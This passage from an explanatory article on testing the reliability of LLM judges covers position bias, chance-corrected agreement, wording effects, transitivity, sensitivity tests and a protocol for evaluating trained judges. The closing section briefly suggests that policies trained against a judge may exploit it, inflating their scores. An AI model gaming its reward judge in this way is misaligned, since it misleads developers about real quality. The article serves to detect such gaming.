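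The exact size of these biases is uncertain because a judge that can declare ties may pick the first response less than half the time without being biased. Ties seem to have affected some results. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported bias of 0.057. Without ties, it would have to flip on at least 11.4% of pairs to show that much bias, but it flipped on 7.7%. Ties probably don't explain the bias reported for Qwen 3 8B, because it would have had to declare them on 38% of pairs.

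Consistency also varied between benchmarks. The 16 judges tested for flips had a median flip rate of about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting agreement corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters, such as a judge and a person:

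κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often they agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. On RewardBench with shuffled positions, chance agreement is about one half, so an accuracy of 95.6% should give a kappa of about 0.91. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa was 0.898. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate a judge's consistency when one verdict is very common.

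On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement and attributed the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511, which would imply a chance agreement of 69%. The paper's own estimate of chance agreement is about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. A more likely reason for the gap is that the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Developers should calculate both figures on the same pairs.

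Kappa doesn't correct for bias either. If a judge always picks the longer response, the kappa between its verdicts in the two orders is a perfect 1.

Some statistics that seem to measure a judge mostly describe the test set. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The error rates were far more informative, because they showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those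 present.

### Separating a wording effect from repeat noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted repeat noise when they measured the effect of rewording. The same correction for any transformation is

excess flip rate = flip rate after the transformation − flip rate when the same input is repeated

With few repeats per prompt, random variation can look like an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, derive a correction and test it on over a million judgments from six judges. They measure how much more often two verdicts disagree when the wording can differ than when it is the same. The simple estimate compares how often each verdict occurred under each wording. The corrected estimate counts agreement only between separate runs, so it never compares a verdict with itself.

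In one test of the correction, a Qwen judge received identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs per prompt and order, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In another comparison, the correction changed which of two judges seemed more sensitive to wording.

The correction also showed that lowering the temperature can make a judge both more repeatable and more dependent on wording. Suppose a judge picks response A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Two runs disagree 48% of the time with the same wording and 52% with different wordings. At temperature 0, the judge always gives the more likely answer, so the rates become 0% and 100%, even though its underlying preferences haven't changed.

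The next table shows this for Qwen3.6-27B on 40 items with 48 wordings. The last row covers votes in which four runs, two in each order, split evenly between the responses.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated runs | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| Wording effect, simple estimate | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Wording effect, corrected estimate | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |
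| Evenly split votes | 19.1% | 38.8% |

The simple estimate did not change, because the fall in noise happened to cancel the rise in the wording effect. The corrected estimate also rose for Gemma4-31B, though by less, and it rose for both judges on 320 new items.

### Does a more stable judge make better decisions?

The measured gain depends partly on how ties are scored. When each vote combined four runs and every tie counted as an abstention, lowering Qwen's temperature to 0 reduced its accuracy by 1.9 points. When ties in the same verdicts were settled by coin toss, accuracy rose by 8.0 points. The results differ because ties were 19.7 points more common at temperature 0, and a coin toss gets half of them right on average. Neither change in accuracy is clearly different from zero on these 40 items, although accuracy with coin tosses also rose in every later set of items.

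Position bias caused most of the ties. In 905 of 929 evenly split votes at temperature 0, the judge had in all four runs picked whichever response came first. *Second-Order Response Laws* illustrates the problem using a judge that picks the right response 60% of the time on average, with two runs in each order. If the judge is right 60% of the time in each order, at least three of the four runs are right 47.5% of the time. If it is always right in one order and right 20% of the time in the other, the number of correct runs varies less, but at least three are right only 36% of the time.

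Cooling also reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 12.8 points, mostly by replacing them with abstentions. This is useful if a person reviews the abstentions, but less so if the developer needs a winner every time.

Measuring these sources of variation can help developers choose how to use a judge, but the benefit so far is small. On 120 new items, the researchers used earlier measurements to choose between a single run and a four-run vote. Averaged over eight settings, choosing this way was 3.4 points more accurate than always voting, but only 0.9 points more accurate than always using a single run.

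### Do the verdicts form a ranking?

Transitivity can also be tested without correct answers. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. SAGE, a 2025 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, includes a test of this. For each question, the judge compares every pair of six responses in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

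Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1 on the easy set and 4.1 on the hard one, and GPT-5 scored 2.2 and 6.7. These scores are a poor measure of transitivity because they also count conflicts between the verdicts from the two orders. When the two verdicts on a pair conflict, no ranking can fit both, so the pair adds at least 1 to the score. On the hard set, GPT-5 gave conflicting verdicts on 43.6% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for at least 6.5 of its 6.7. Across the 13 judges on that set, these conflicts account for at least 89% to 98% of the score, depending on the judge.

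A transitivity test can reveal problems that a swap test misses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each verdict stayed the same after the responses swapped positions. Such cycles may be rare. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, and a few documents accounted for most of the violations. The test was therefore more useful for finding documents that the judge evaluated unreliably than for repairing rankings.

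Feng and colleagues suggest that SAGE can stand in for accuracy. Across the 13 judges, its transitivity score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with error rates on RewardBench 2. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, as with accuracy and flip rate on LLMBar. It probably also reflects the range of judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests. The correlation may help a developer choose among existing judges, but it doesn't show that training a judge to be more consistent will make it more accurate. J4R's swap consistency, for example, rose by 12 points on JudgeBench with almost no gain in average accuracy.

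Coherence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but less transitive. A judge that ranks responses by length would get 0, the best possible score, on SAGE's test.

SAGE's inconsistency rate for people isn't directly comparable with the rate for a model. Different people judged the two orders, so the human rate includes ordinary disagreement between people.

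### Does the verdict change when it should?

None of the tests so far would detect a judge that ignores part of its input. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using medical conversations from HealthBench, each with a criterion that a response either meets or fails. They had Mistral-7B write a criterion with the opposite meaning, then had the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assess the same response against both.

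When the criterion was reversed, the judge's verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases where Gemma had written the response, and in 32.2% where Llama had. In a second experiment, the criterion stayed the same and the judge was given one response meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 cases. A judge like this could score very well on a test of reworded criteria, because it often keeps its verdict even when the criterion means the opposite.

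Some of these failures may come from the test rather than the judge. Opposite criteria don't always deserve opposite verdicts. For example, a response that mentions no dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the new responses, and the researchers describe only a qualitative check of them. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small, old judge, so current frontier models may do much better.

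Chen and colleagues found high invariance and low sensitivity in seven judges. They advise against averaging the two into one score, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after any edit would both average 0.5, although neither is useful. Sensitivity also depends on how readily a judge changes its verdict. To compare judges fairly, the researchers ask each for a graded score, choose cutoffs for turning the scores into verdicts, and compare sensitivity at the same level of invariance.

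An average over different kinds of edit can hide a specific weakness. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more certain, such as deleting "may". The difference in sensitivity averaged 0.12. A developer whose judge checks medical or scientific claims would want to know about this weakness before training the judge to ignore changes in wording.

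### A protocol for testing a trained judge

The table combines these checks. The baseline should be a judge that had the same amount of ordinary training, because general training data alone can account for much of a gain in robustness.

| Test | What to do | Evidence of a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Judge the original pairs in both orders | Average accuracy rises or holds steady |
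| Repeat noise | Run identical inputs at least three times, at the temperature used in practice | The excess flip rate falls, and not because noise has risen |
| Untrained transformations | Use kinds of change, and places in the prompt, that were absent from training | Transformed accuracy rises |
| Correct and misleading cues | Put the same cue on the better response, then on the worse one | Accuracy rises with misleading cues, without a larger loss with correct ones |
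| Relevant changes | Make edits that people agree should alter the verdict | Sensitivity doesn't fall |
| Optimization | Train a policy against the judge and grade it another way | The policy improves by the outside measure |

The test sets need checking too. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules that use only surface features could match 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In their RewardBench data, the shorter response was the right one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that learned to penalize length could gain accuracy there without judging any better. Developers can run a surface-feature rule on their own test set to see how much of the judge's score it reproduces.

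A benchmark also needs a few thousand pairs to reliably detect a gain of 2 points in average accuracy, so one with 350 pairs is too small.

The cue test must include both halves to detect a judge that has learned to penalize a cue, as the models trained on JudgeBiasBench's cues may have done. Accuracy should be equal in both halves only for cues that carry no information about quality, such as position or empty padding.

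A judge that passes today may do worse on responses from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on mathematics responses from weaker models and tested them on responses from stronger ones. Consistent accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Retraining on the stronger models' responses consistently helped, so the drop can't be explained only by stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, though that may have contributed. Developers should repeat the tests whenever the models being judged change.

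### Testing a judge by what it trains

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge's overall agreement with people can be a misleading guide to how well it picks the best of several responses. Overall agreement includes easy comparisons between good and bad responses, but picking the best response often depends on close calls between good ones.

The test that needs the least compute is a tournament. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) had each judge choose the best of eight responses through repeated comparisons, then used Claude Sonnet 5 to evaluate the winners. This shows whether the judge picks good responses from those a policy already writes, but not what the policy would learn to exploit, because the tournament doesn't train the policy.

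Full training is slower, but it directly tests how a reward model affects the resulting policy. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained four policies with the same starting point, prompts and settings, changing only the reward model. Independent evaluators then assessed the policies. Each run lasted 100 steps, which may be too short for some exploits to appear. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also measured how often a judge gave every response in a group the same reward. Such groups provide no training signal in GRPO, so a perfectly consistent judge can still be of little use for training.

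The final evaluation must use a different judge from the one used in training. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions and used the training judge and two outside judges to score the models before and after training. The table shows the gains in points.

| Policy | Training judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
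| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Most of the improvement also appeared in the outside judges' scores, but in five of six cases the gain was smaller than in the training judge's scores. Part of the difference may come from models exploiting the training judge, and part from the judges using the scale differently. For Olmo, the gain was slightly larger than the training judge's with one outside judge and about a third smaller with the other, so a single outside judge isn't enough. All three judges could also share a bias, such as favoring detailed instructions. Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. For other tasks, developers need people to compare at least a sample of the responses.
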